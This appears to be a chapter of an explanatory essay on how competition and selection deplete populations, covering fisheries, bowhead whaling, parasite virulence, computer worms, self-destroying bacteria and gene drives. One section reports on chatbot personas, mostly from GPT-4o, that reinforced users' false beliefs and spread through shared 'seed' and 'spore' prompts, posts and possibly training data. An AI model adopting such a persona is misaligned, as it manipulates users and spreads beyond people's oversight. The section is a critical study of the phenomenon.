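Each of the four fleets in this game does the best it can given what the others do, yet each ends up with about 60% of what it could have had. *Fish Wars* extends the model to any number of countries and to coalitions among them.

The model's assumptions guarantee that the stock never reaches zero, even with a hundred fleets. No fleet will risk a catch of zero, and the fish recover unrealistically fast when there are few of them. With a hundred fleets, the steady stock is 0.009, and the fish left after each harvest multiply more than a hundredfold in a year, which no whale population can do. The model is better evidence that competition lowers a stock than that competitors will stop short of destroying it.

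Fleets that meet every year can also punish each other. Suppose the two fleets agree to the joint plan, and each threatens to return to the fish war for good if the other cheats. A fleet that cheated could take 39% of the stock for one year instead of 26%, but it would lose more in the following years, so the agreement holds at this discount factor. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, works out when such threats can achieve the best joint result. The threats work only if each fleet can see what the other has caught, which is easy in the bay at Alanya but hard on the high seas.

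### The eastern Arctic bowhead

Whalers from several European countries began hunting bowhead whales between Greenland and Spitsbergen in about 1611. Bowheads are slow and docile, and they float when dead. Allen and Keay (2006), in *Bowhead Whales in the Eastern Arctic, 1611–1911*, used port records and other sources to estimate each nation's catch, and from this estimated that there were about 52,500 adults in 1611. In 1911 the crew of a British ship spent a whole season off east Greenland without seeing a bowhead.

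On average, the hunt exceeded the sustainable level only slightly. Allen and Keay estimate the maximum sustainable yield at 535 whales a year, and whalers landed an average of 544 a year from 1611 to 1828. For every ten whales landed, about two more escaped and died of their wounds, which brings the deaths to roughly 650 a year. In the 1680s, whalers landed about 1,500 a year. The population fell quickly at the end, from 7,888 in 1803 to 1,134 in 1828.

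These figures are less exact than they look. Nobody knows how fast this population bred, so Allen and Keay used birth and death rates from bowheads in the Bering Sea and assumed 1,000 whales were left in 1911. Earlier estimates of the original population ranged from 24,000 to 46,000.

British whalers competed with the Dutch from about 1750, so open access is an obvious possible explanation for the depletion of the whales. To test it, Allen and Keay (2004), in *Saving the Whales*, asked whether rules designed to maximize the Dutch industry's profits would also have saved the whales. Such rules would have done so under the usual assumptions of fisheries models. But Allen and Keay consider those assumptions implausible here, and under more realistic ones no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the stock.

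We would expect this from Clark's argument, because the whales breed so slowly. With a birth rate of 7% and a death rate of 5%, even an uncrowded population grows by at most 2% a year, and because calves take 15 years to mature, the limit is closer to 1%. Almost any other investment would have returned more than leaving the whales to breed. The result comes from a model of one industry, so it can't show what a real Dutch monopolist would have done, but it does cast doubt on whether ending the competition would have been enough to save the whales.

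Better hunting also weakened the protection that hunting costs normally give a shrinking population. In *The First Great Whale Extinction*, Allen and Keay attribute the final collapse to a rapid rise in British productivity after 1750. When a crew can catch more whales from the same population, hunting stays profitable even when fewer whales remain. The only long recovery, from 1719 to 1737, came after the Dutch had sent part of their fleet to a different bowhead population in the Davis Strait, west of Greenland.

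The answer changes if the hunters value living whales. Conrad (1987), in *Bioeconomics and the Bowhead Whale*, studied the bowheads that Alaska Native communities hunt, and assumed that these communities benefit from the size of the whale population as well as from the catch. Under that assumption, the best plan was to keep 4,000 to 13,500 whales and catch 40 to 145 a year.

### An owner who can leave

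Full knowledge doesn't guarantee that a stock will survive. The competing fleets in the fish war understand their fishery perfectly and still deplete it, and Clark's owner kills the last whale after correctly calculating that this is the most profitable choice. But that owner needs whales only as a source of money. Once they are gone, the owner lives on the interest and can invest in something else, as Dutch merchants could when they gave up whaling in 1803.

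An agent that needs the stock to survive can't replace it with other income. If a community could eat only whale and had nobody to trade with, killing 75,000 whales at once would bring it a few years of food and then starvation. It couldn't get the yearly income, worth 7,500 whales, that tempted the owner.

Even so, a community that depends on whales may deplete them if it is impatient. Suppose its benefit is the logarithm of its catch, as in the fish war, and it discounts the future at 10% a year while a small whale population grows at 5%. Its best plan is then to eat about a tenth of the remaining whales each year, which shrinks the population by about 5% a year. In this model the population never reaches zero, but real whales would at some point be too few to breed.

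## Virulence: how much harm a parasite does to its host

Clark's whale owner could sell the whales and live on the interest, but when a host dies, most of the parasites in it die too. Many parasites still kill their hosts, because their offspring can move to another host first. Biologists call the harm a parasite does to its host virulence, and usually model it as the extra death rate among infected hosts.

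For much of the twentieth century, many biologists expected parasites to become harmless eventually, since a parasite that kills its hosts destroys what it needs to live. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* (2026) calls this the "avirulence hypothesis" and dates the first important criticisms of it to the 1940s. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson and the ecologist Robert May did much to displace it in 1982. They asked which strain causes the most new infections, and that strain need not be the mildest.

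### The trade-off between spreading and killing

Anderson and May scored a strain by R₀, the number of new infections that one infected host causes when all the other hosts are still uninfected:

R₀ = βN / (μ + α + γ)

Here N is the number of hosts that could catch the parasite and β is the transmission rate, so βN is the number of new infections per day. An infection ends when the host dies of something else (at rate μ), dies of the infection (at rate α, the virulence) or recovers (at rate γ). The average infection therefore lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) days.

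If α could change without affecting anything else, the best strain would do no harm at all. But a parasite usually spreads by multiplying inside its host, and multiplying damages the host, so β tends to rise with α. Suppose that β grows as √α, so that four times the virulence gives twice the transmission. Raising α by 1% then raises the top of the fraction by about 0.5%. It raises the bottom by 1% of α's share of the total. The increase pays until α makes up half of the bottom, which happens when

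α = μ + γ

The best virulence is therefore above zero and below the maximum. In the table, μ + γ is set to 0.1 a day, so a harmless infection would last ten days, and the highest R₀ is set to 4.

| Virulence α (per day) | Hosts killed | Days infectious | New infections per day | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 9.1 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
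| 1 | 91% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

The most successful strain kills half of its hosts. The strain that kills 1% of its hosts dies out because each case causes fewer than one new case.

This result depends on transmission rising more and more slowly as virulence increases. If β rose in direct proportion to α, R₀ would keep rising with virulence, and the most harmful strain possible would do best.

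The rates μ and γ work rather like a discount rate. If a host will probably die or recover soon whatever the parasite does, later transmission from that host is worth less, and the best α rises. Experiments partly support this. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) reviews several in which parasites evolved to be more virulent when researchers shortened their hosts' lives. In another experiment, replacing 80% of the hosts made the parasite milder, perhaps because fewer strains then competed inside each host.

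R₀ also doesn't measure how quickly new infections happen, which matters at the start of an epidemic. In the example above, a strain with a virulence of 1.6 a day kills 94% of its hosts and has an R₀ of only 1.9. But while uninfected hosts are plentiful, its cases grow at a rate of 1.5 a day, compared with 0.6 for the strain with the highest R₀, which is 4. Once that strain has reached a steady level, only about a quarter of the hosts are still uninfected. The more virulent strain then causes about 0.5 new infections per case, too few to keep it from dying out.

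Cressler and colleagues found the same pattern across many models, and one experiment supports it well. Two strains of a virus that infects bacteria competed in the laboratory. The more virulent strain led early in the epidemic and the milder one led later, as a mathematical model had predicted.

### Myxoma virus in Australia

The myxoma virus causes a harmless lump in the skin of its natural host, a South American forest rabbit called the tapeti. In the European rabbit it causes myxomatosis, which swells the head and eyelids and is usually fatal. Mosquitoes and fleas pick up the virus on their mouthparts when they bite through infected skin and carry it to the next rabbit.

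By 1950 Australia probably had hundreds of millions of European rabbits, which were ruining crops and pasture. Between March and November of that year, scientists injected wild rabbits with myxoma virus at five sites in the Murray Valley (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*). The virus spread poorly and seemed to die out, but it reappeared in December. Floods had left so many mosquitoes that it spread across south-eastern Australia within months. Observers at the time guessed that it killed tens of millions of rabbits, and some local populations fell by 99% or more.

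Frank Fenner, an Australian virologist, tracked what happened to the virus next. He and his colleagues injected each virus they collected from the field into a few laboratory rabbits, usually five or six. The laboratory rabbits were the same species as the wild ones but had not been through the epidemics, so they gave a fixed standard. The researchers sorted the viruses into grades of virulence, and later split grade 3 in two.

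| Grade | Infected rabbits killed | Average survival (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 13 or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–28 |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 |
| 5 | under 50% | – |

The released strain was grade 1 and killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly milder strains had become dominant within two years, even though people kept releasing virulent virus. These strains still killed at least 90% of infected rabbits, but more slowly. For the next 30 years, most field viruses were grade 3.

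Researchers also let mosquitoes feed on infected laboratory rabbits and checked how many of the insects passed the virus on. More of them transmitted grade 4 virus than any other grade. Grade 1 virus soon reached high levels in the skin but killed the rabbit early, while the rabbit's immune system quickly brought grade 5 virus under control. Anderson and May's theory requires this peak at intermediate virulence, and the myxoma data helped to inspire the theory.

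The mosquito experiment doesn't explain why grade 3, rather than grade 4, was the most common in the field. Kerr and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the rabbits were changing too. Wild rabbits at Lake Urana in New South Wales went through seven yearly outbreaks. Each year researchers infected rabbits from the site that had never had the disease, always with the same strain, and the death rate fell from 90% to 26%. Resistant rabbits control the infection sooner, so a strain that spreads best from laboratory rabbits is too mild to spread well from resistant ones. In the formula, resistance raises γ, which raises the best α.

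In *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017), Kerr, Andrew Read and others reported the next stage after comparing viruses from the 1950s and the 1990s in laboratory rabbits with no resistance. Most of the 1990s viruses caused a highly lethal collapse similar to septic shock. According to Penn State's *Viruses up their game in arms race with immune system*, the rabbits' immune defences failed and bacteria overran their bodies, often without the usual skin lesions or fever.

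In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) tested viruses from 2012 to 2015 and found that virulence varied widely. Three of the first five killed every susceptible rabbit within 13 days. Another was so mild that five of the six rabbits infected with it were still eating and drinking on day 19, when the researchers ended the trial.

These results do not show that wild rabbits now die at the rate they did in 1950, because the tests use animals without the resistance that wild rabbits have evolved. The same viruses tended to be less deadly in a laboratory line that turned out to have some resistance. The cause of death has also changed. Antibacterial drugs extended the survival of rabbits infected with one 1990s virus from about 12 days to 16, but made no difference with the original strain. The researchers therefore doubt that old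 and new virulence grades are directly comparable. Cooke (2024), in *Problems with Fenner and Marshall's method of estimating myxoma virus virulence*, argues that flaws in the grading delayed the discovery that the virus had kept pace with the rabbits' resistance.

This case is stronger evidence than the reindeer on a single island, because it happened twice. In 1952 a landowner in France injected two wild rabbits with a different strain from the one released in Australia, and it spread through Europe. Milder viruses and resistant rabbits evolved there too, yet the Australian and British viruses share almost no mutations. But even a "moderate" grade 3 virus killed 70–95% of rabbits without resistance. In the early 1990s, rabbit numbers in Australia's farming areas were still about 5% of their level before the release.

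### Why selection does not spare the host

The milder strains spread in Australia because a rabbit that lived longer infected more mosquitoes. Any benefit to the rabbits was a by-product, and this kind of benefit disappears when something else keeps the hosts alive. Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens, has become more virulent since farmers began vaccinating their flocks against it. The vaccines keep the birds alive without stopping them from catching or passing on the virus. As Cressler and colleagues explain, vaccinated flocks can therefore sustain strains that would otherwise kill their hosts too quickly to persist.

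Competition inside a single host also favours harm. Suppose a host catches two strains from the table, one with a virulence of 0.1 a day and the other with 1. If each multiplies and spreads as it would alone, the host lasts only 0.8 days on average. In that time the milder strain causes 0.7 new infections, down from the 4 it would have caused alone, while the harsher one causes 2.1. The harsher strain kills a host that the milder one would have left alive for longer, much as one fishing fleet can catch the fish that another leaves in the water.

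In experiments with rodent malaria, the strains that destroyed the most red blood cells also dominated mixed infections, which fits this account. However, models predict less harm when the strains in a host are close relatives, because a strain that exploits the host less helps copies of its own genes in the other strains.

Bruce Levin and James Bull described another way that parasites come to harm their hosts in *Short-sighted evolution and the virulence of pathogenic microorganisms* (1994). Parasites evolve within a host as well as between hosts, so a mutant can thrive inside one body without ever leaving it. Some bacteria that cause meningitis normally live in the nose and throat, and spread to other people from there. A variant that gets into the fluid around the brain finds space and food with few competitors, so it multiplies and may kill the patient. Selection within the host favours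 this variant for a few days, even though bacteria in that fluid have almost no way to reach another person. The trade-off theory can't explain such harm as a side effect of transmission, because the harm doesn't help the bacteria spread. In other cases, selection can drive a whole population extinct.

Parasites evolve to do less harm when a strain bears more of the loss it causes. A parasite that passes from parent to offspring needs its host to survive and breed. In experiments, parasites became milder when more of their transmission was from parent to offspring, and harsher when more of it was between unrelated hosts. Limited movement also favours milder strains. A harsh strain that can reach only nearby hosts soon runs out of uninfected ones, while a milder strain still has some left. Where hosts mix freely, the harsh strain can keep reaching new ones.

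### How well the theory has held up

The trade-off is widely accepted, but relatively few studies have measured it. Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019), in *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, went through more than 6,000 papers and found 29 studies with usable data. These gave strong evidence that parasites that multiply faster do more harm and also transmit more. But the results varied too much to show whether the gains in transmission level off. This is a serious gap, because the theory predicts a moderate optimum only if they do. They concluded that the evidence gave "partial support" to the theory.

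Evidence for the trade-off is mixed. *Attenuation of HIV severity by slightly deleterious mutations* describes HIV as one of the few pathogens in which researchers have shown it. In *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen*, the bacterial isolates that caused more swelling around infected birds' eyes also spread faster to cage-mates. But in *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens*, Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues (2017) compared 61 human pathogens and found that the slower-growing ones were more virulent, the opposite of what they expected. This is evidence against a general rule across species, but it is weaker evidence about strains of one species, which the theory mainly concerns.

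Measurement is part of the difficulty. In the formula, α is a death rate, but many studies record the share of patients who die. In the square-root example, the best strain kills half of its hosts whatever μ and γ are. If hosts began to recover twice as fast, selection would push α up, but someone who recorded only the share killed would see no change. Cressler and colleagues complain that experiments seldom measure the quantities in the models, and that modellers seldom use quantities that experimenters can measure.

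The sharpest criticism concerns the theory's use in public health, where some biologists had proposed that measures to reduce transmission would also make diseases evolve to be milder. Ebert and Bull (2003), in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, found "little theoretical justification and no empirical evidence" for this plan. One reason for doubt is that, in the simple model, halving N halves R₀ for every strain, so the same virulence is still the best once a disease has settled in.

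Rules that predict virulence from how a parasite travels have had mixed success. Paul Ewald, an American biologist, argued that a parasite can do more harm and still spread if mosquitoes carry it, or if it can survive in soil or water, because it doesn't need its host to walk around. Later models showed that the mosquito rule does not hold in general. They support the rule about soil and water under most conditions, but the data are less clear. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* lists 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and finds no common relationship between virulence and transmission. Silva and Koella (2025), in *Virulence Evolution*, found that the lines of a mosquito parasite that did more harm inside the host survived less well outside it, which may complicate the rule about soil and water.

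### Two computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The two worms below did not mutate, so selection could not adjust how much harm they did. Their programmers set that in advance, and the results show how the timing of damage affects spread.

Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It did not alter files, but each infected machine sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues measured the outbreak in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. After about three minutes, infected machines were together sending 55 million packets a second, and growth slowed because Slammer had saturated some of the network links it needed to spread. The slowdown came too late to protect most targets,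 and the worm infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in all.

The Witty worm, released in March 2004, destroyed data on machines running certain firewall programs. According to Shannon and Moore's *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (2004), it infected about 12,000 machines and reached most of them in about 45 minutes. Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random internet addresses, overwrote a random 65-kilobyte piece of its own disk, and repeated the cycle until it crashed.

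It mattered that the worm sent 20,000 copies of itself before each write to the disk. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a batch that size had roughly a one in 18 chance of reaching a vulnerable machine. An infected machine therefore had to survive about 18 disk writes, or 1.2 megabytes of damage, to infect one other. Most disks held tens of gigabytes, so they could survive that. If the author had set the worm to damage the disk after every 20 copies, an infected machine would have had to survive about 1.2 gigabytes of damage, in nearly 18,000 places, to infect another. Most machines would probably have crashed first, and the worm might never have spread.

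### AI personas as parasites

In 2025 Adele Lopez applied the idea of parasitism to chatbots in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Lopez described a family of personas, or characters adopted by chatbots, that talked about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Users posted long manifestos to Reddit on the personas' behalf. They also shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which store the details of one persona so it can be revived.

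Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found almost no such cases before January 2025. The number of cases jumped in early April. Most began with GPT-4o, then available in ChatGPT. They became less common after OpenAI withdrew the model in August, although it restored it within days. Lopez judged most of the relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs. This is one person's reading of public posts, so it can't show how common such cases were or how much harm they did.

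Raymond Douglas took the comparison further in *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026) by asking what parasite biology would predict. Douglas argues that the thing that copies itself is a pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. Even a sincerely friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. The expected harm depends on how the pattern spreads.

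| Route | What it requires of the user | Harm Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | Stays well enough to keep chatting | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Posts that recruit other users | Stays well enough to keep posting | Higher |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | Uploads it once | Can be highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | Uncertain, with no selection against harming people |

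The second row relies on the mosquito comparison, the part of Ewald's argument that later models did not support as a general rule. Douglas also points out that a user's dramatic breakdown might attract attention and help the pattern spread. Most diseases have no close parallel to this. The table is best read as a set of guesses to test.

Douglas made four predictions:

- Within about a year, distinct strains will appear that specialize in different routes and different kinds of people.
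- Features that help a pattern spread, such as making seeds and campaigning for AI rights, will persist, while decoration such as spirals will drift.
- If AI companies suppress the personas, subtler ones will appear within months.
- Harm will split into very mild and very severe cases, with fewer in between. Douglas was least sure of this one.

The first has the clearest test. If the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. The parasite comparison would be less useful if individual personas commonly used several routes at once.

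Douglas lists several ways the comparison could fail. Patterns of text can mix far more freely than genes, so a strain may not stay distinct. Language models, unlike natural selection, can reason about what will spread. Companies replace their models every few months, so a pattern may lose its host before it adapts. People also control the training, the products and the websites where this happens.

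Some readers went further and denied that the personas evolve in a Darwinian way. Training shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal numbers, and companies then copy those numbers exactly, without the small errors that natural selection works on. One such account held that GPT-4o had simply learned that mystical talk pleased certain users. Douglas replied that much of human culture spreads through a mixture of planning and selection, and that these patterns may too.

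The objection is strong for the models but weaker for the prompts. People copy seeds, alter them and drop the ones that fail, which is enough for some selection. Lopez tried a few on the newer GPT-5 and about half worked, so a seed can outlast the model it came from. But Lopez also reports that people and their chatbots deliberately designed and tested seeds, and neither essay shows that seeds that spread better displaced those that spread worse.

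Another objection is that the comparison leaves out the users' reasons. One reader of Lopez's essay suggested that people who post these texts may think they are helping a conscious being in distress. If so, predicting which texts will spread requires knowing what people find believable. β in the formula would then depend mostly on human psychology, which the parasite theory does little to explain.

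The evidence on the predictions is thin and informal, and nobody appears to have published a count of strains by route. In early 2026 a moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk guessed that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Someone who had tracked a set of the original cases found in December 2025 that only about half were still active. One of the sceptical readers noted that new cases seemed to have stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was permanently gone. This suggests that the patterns depended heavily on one model, which fits the training explanation better than the idea of a parasite adapting to new hosts. The first prediction remains unsettled, because Douglas had said strains might take longer to separate if the phenomenon stayed small.

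## Laboratory populations that evolve or grow themselves to extinction

Milder strains of myxoma virus spread in Australia because rabbits that lived longer infected more mosquitoes. Many traits have no similar limit on the harm they do. A trait can spread because its carriers outcompete their rivals, even while it shrinks the whole population. Sometimes it keeps spreading until the population dies out, which biologists call evolutionary suicide.

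The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane explained in 1932 how competition could lead a population to evolve to extinction, and trees are the standard example. A taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbours, so tallness spreads. But wood takes energy that could have gone into seeds, and once every tree is tall, none gets more light than before. The forest makes fewer seeds with each increase in height. In most such cases the population would dwindle until a bad year killed the rest. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, call that deterioration, and reserve "suicide" for cases where selection itself makes the population unable to persist.

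### Why the final drop is usually sudden

In most models, selection can drive a population to extinction only if its numbers fall abruptly to zero at the end. Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2000), in *Evolutionary Suicide and Evolution of Dispersal in Structured Metapopulations*, proved this for a population spread over many habitat patches.

The reason is easiest to see by supposing that the decline is gradual. Let x be the share of its energy that each plant puts into seeds, and suppose the population can survive only if x is above some critical value c. Close to c, Dieckmann and Ferrière write the growth rate per plant as

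r·[(x − c) − N/K]

where N is the size of the population and r and K are positive constants. Growth stops when N = K(x − c), so the population shrinks smoothly to nothing as x falls towards c. A mutant with a different value, x′, then grows at the rate r·(x′ − x). This is positive only if x′ is larger than x, so the only mutants that can spread are those that move the population away from danger. When few plants are left, there are few rivals to shade, and a trait that helps only against rivals stops paying.

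The rule has exceptions. In some models of sexually transmitted infections, hosts have as many partners in a small population as in a large one. The infection therefore spreads just as easily when few hosts remain, and both can decline smoothly to zero.

An abrupt drop usually requires a threshold below which a population cannot replace itself, like the minimum viable number of whales in Cropper's analysis. This can happen when animals in a sparse population struggle to find mates. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, modelled consumers that feed on a resource of this kind. Left alone, the resource settles at a level of 1, and it dies out if it ever falls below 0.125. A mutant consumer that harvests 10% harder gets 10% more food from the same stock and suffers no more from crowding than its neighbours do, so harder harvesting always spreads. With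 the values that Parvinen and Dieckmann chose, the two populations settle at these levels:

| Harvesting intensity | Resource | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 4.30 | 0 | 0 |

Beyond an intensity of about 3, harder harvesting reduces the number of consumers, but those that harvest hardest still outcompete the rest. At an intensity of 4.28, the resource is still at 31% of its natural level, so the consumers have plenty left to compete for. At 4.30, the resource can no longer grow fast enough to replace what the consumers take, and both die out.

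Parvinen and Dieckmann also studied a version in which consumers affect each other only through the food they eat. Selection then steadily raises a single fixed measure, the efficiency of harvesting. The population goes extinct despite this steady improvement, because the most efficient consumer can be too efficient for its food supply. Before extinction, its numbers swing up and down more and more violently, whereas in the version in the table they decline first.

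Selection also has to push the population towards the threshold. If harvesting harder used up enough of the consumer's energy, for example, the trait would stop spreading before it reached 4.28.

### Bacteria that acidify their own medium

A population can also destroy itself by growing, without any new trait spreading. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* in a well-mixed liquid containing 1% glucose. The cells turned the sugar into acids, and the pH fell from 7 to about 4, a thousandfold increase in acidity. *Paenibacillus* cannot survive at that pH. The population grew, then suddenly began to die, and after 24 hours the researchers could find no living cells.

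To check that the acid was responsible, they added a phosphate buffer, which resists changes in pH. With ten times as much buffer as in the first experiment, the bacteria survived. At an intermediate level, cultures that started crowded died within a day, while those that started sparse lived. The researchers then moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid every day. With intermediate buffering, numbers swung up and down, because a crowded culture killed most of its own cells and the few left to start the next day grew well.

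Several conditions that normally harm bacteria also rescued them. Cultures with little sugar survived because they never grew dense enough to make much acid. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt had the same effect, although high doses killed the cells directly.

Ratzke and colleagues screened 119 strains of soil bacteria and tested the 20 or so that changed the pH most. Five of these, about a quarter, died with little buffer but grew with plenty. That fraction applies only to the strongest pH-changers, not to soil bacteria in general. A companion paper, *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, describes *Pseudomonas veronii*, another species, which dies because it makes its surroundings too alkaline. These tests used shaken tubes of sugar water, so they can't show how often such deaths happen in natural soil. But the soil the researchers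 measured resisted changes in pH slightly less than their medium did, and bacteria can be as dense in soil as they were in the tubes.

Selection may not have removed this destructive behavior because a cell that ate more slowly would be the only one to lose growth, while every cell in the tube would share the benefit. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that fast eating may have evolved for the same reason as evolutionary suicide, but they did not compete fast eaters against slow ones.

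Several species of *Burkholderia* bacteria avoid the problem by releasing chemical signals that show how crowded they are and changing their metabolism before the medium becomes deadly. Mutants that lack the signalling system kill themselves off. The normal strains cannot plan, yet they respond to the damage in time, which Moxnes's reindeer managers mostly failed to do.

### Cheating strains of a social bacterium

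*Myxococcus xanthus*, another soil bacterium, survives famine by cooperating. Tens of thousands of starving cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into hardy spores and most of the others die. Biologists have found mutants, called cheaters, that make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer published the best-known experiment on these strains in 2003. They put mixtures of cheaters and cooperators through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. The outcome depended on the strain. Some cheaters lived alongside the cooperators with little effect on total numbers, while others persisted only after a severe crash. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the cooperators survived, and in others the whole population went extinct.

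A hypothetical example shows how a small group of cheaters can do this. Suppose a cheating cell leaves three spores for every one that a cooperating cell leaves, and 1 cell in 100 is a cheater at the start. After four cycles cheaters make up 45% of the population, and after eight they make up 98.5%. If the number of spores is proportional to the share of cooperators, a culture that used to leave 1,000 spores leaves 15 after eight cycles and, on average, fewer than one after twelve. The cheaters' threefold advantage stays the same throughout, so selection continues to favor them.

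*Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that later experiments have produced similar crashes and some further extinctions. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* applies the same logic to soil microbes that release enzymes to digest dead matter. All nearby cells can feed on the digested matter, so a cell that makes less enzyme saves energy and loses nothing. In the model, when a large population lives at a single isolated site, selection reduces enzyme production until the microbes die out.

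Cooperators can also evolve defences. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes a *Myxococcus* experiment in which long exposure to cheaters produced a cooperating strain that suppresses them, probably by releasing an inhibitor. Separation can also protect cooperators. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports that a cheater may exploit the strain it descends from but fail against cooperators that evolved elsewhere. A population that crashes within a few cycles may not have time to evolve these defences.

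### Viruses in connected and separated wells

In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and his colleagues tested whether limits on movement can favour restraint. They kept the gut bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that kills it, in many small wells on laboratory plates, and regularly moved samples between wells. The viruses could reach only neighbouring wells in some networks and any well in others.

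Two kinds of virus evolved, which the researchers called "rapacious" and "prudent". Rapacious viruses outcompeted prudent ones when both shared the same bacteria, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had a well to themselves. Prudent viruses came to dominate when movement was local, while rapacious ones evolved when movement was unrestricted.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a well of prudent viruses produces 100 viruses for every 40 from a well of rapacious ones, and that a mixed well produces 30 rapacious viruses and 10 prudent ones. When viruses move only locally, the neighbours of a prudent well mostly hold prudent viruses too, so many wells stay unmixed and prudent viruses benefit from their higher output. When viruses can move to any well, most wells soon contain both kinds, and the rapacious viruses produced in each mixed well outnumber the prudent ones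 three to one.

A follow-up study, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, explains the difference in output. The rapacious viruses enter and leave their hosts quickly but produce less overall because they wipe out the bacteria so fast. Mutations in a single gene were enough to make a virus rapacious, so these viruses could lose their restraint in one step.

Unlike the *Paenibacillus* cultures, the viruses ran out of hosts in individual wells, not across the whole network. Separation made more of the loss fall on the viruses that caused it, whereas the buffer had reduced the damage each cell did.

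Separation may not help when several viruses infect the same bacterium. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* describes an experiment with a different virus in 24 networks of 12 wells each, over about 20 virus generations. The researchers used so many viruses that several usually infected the same bacterium. As the title suggests, selection can then favour fast killers even in a divided population, because speed helps a virus compete with others inside the same host.

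Too little movement can also drive a species extinct. Gyllenberg and colleagues modelled animals that live in many patches, where occasional disasters wipe out whole local populations. If travel is dangerous, animals that stay where they are leave more offspring, so selection reduces movement. But if small groups can survive only with the help of newcomers, the species eventually dies out because too few animals travel.

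### A gene that removes fertile females

A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is engineered DNA that cuts the matching chromosome at the corresponding place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. A parent with one copy of the drive therefore passes it to almost all of its offspring.

In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) aimed such a drive at *doublesex*, a gene that malaria mosquitoes need to develop as females. Females with two copies of the drive are sterile, but females with one copy and males with one or two can still breed, so the drive spreads through them.

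The table shows an idealized version in which half of the males start with one copy of the drive, every carrier that breeds passes it to all its offspring, and mosquitoes mate at random.

| Generation after release | Mosquitoes carrying the drive | Females that are sterile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 92% | 50% |
| 4 | 99% | 76% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 99% |

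Real drives are less efficient than this. In the cages, the drive took 7 to 11 generations to reach every mosquito. Egg production fell as it spread, and the populations then collapsed completely.

The researchers designed this gene to spread, and its carriers are no better than other mosquitoes at finding food or mates, so it is an unusual case of evolutionary suicide, if it counts as one at all. But it shows why a harmful trait may keep its advantage as the population shrinks. A tall tree gains less from its height when it has few neighbours to shade, whereas a gene drive has the same advantage in inheritance however few mosquitoes remain.

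Resistance can stop a drive. Kyrou's team had earlier aimed one at a different fertility gene, according to *Second WIN International Conference*, a report on a 2018 meeting. It spread as predicted for four generations but began to disappear from generation 8, indicating that the mosquitoes had become resistant. A mutation in the target sequence can prevent the drive from cutting it, and if the gene still works, the mutants have far more offspring than the sterile mosquitoes. The team chose *doublesex* because its sequence hardly varies within a species, which suggests that most changes to it are harmful. A mutation that blocks the drive would probably still leave females sterile.

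*Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* reports that the drive eliminated mosquito populations of mixed ages within a year, and that no resistance evolved. But even a large cage holds far fewer mosquitoes than a region of Africa, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a rare resistant mutation would appear in the wild.

A newer design removes most of the drive's ability to spread by itself. In *A male-drive female-sterile system*, Strampelli, Willis and colleagues (2025) made a version in which a single copy sterilizes a female, so only males can pass it on. Even if a male passes it to all his offspring, his daughters have none of their own, and he has about as many carrier sons as an ordinary male has sons. The gene therefore doesn't become more common from one generation to the next. Researchers have to keep releasing carriers, and repeated releases could eliminate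 caged laboratory populations.

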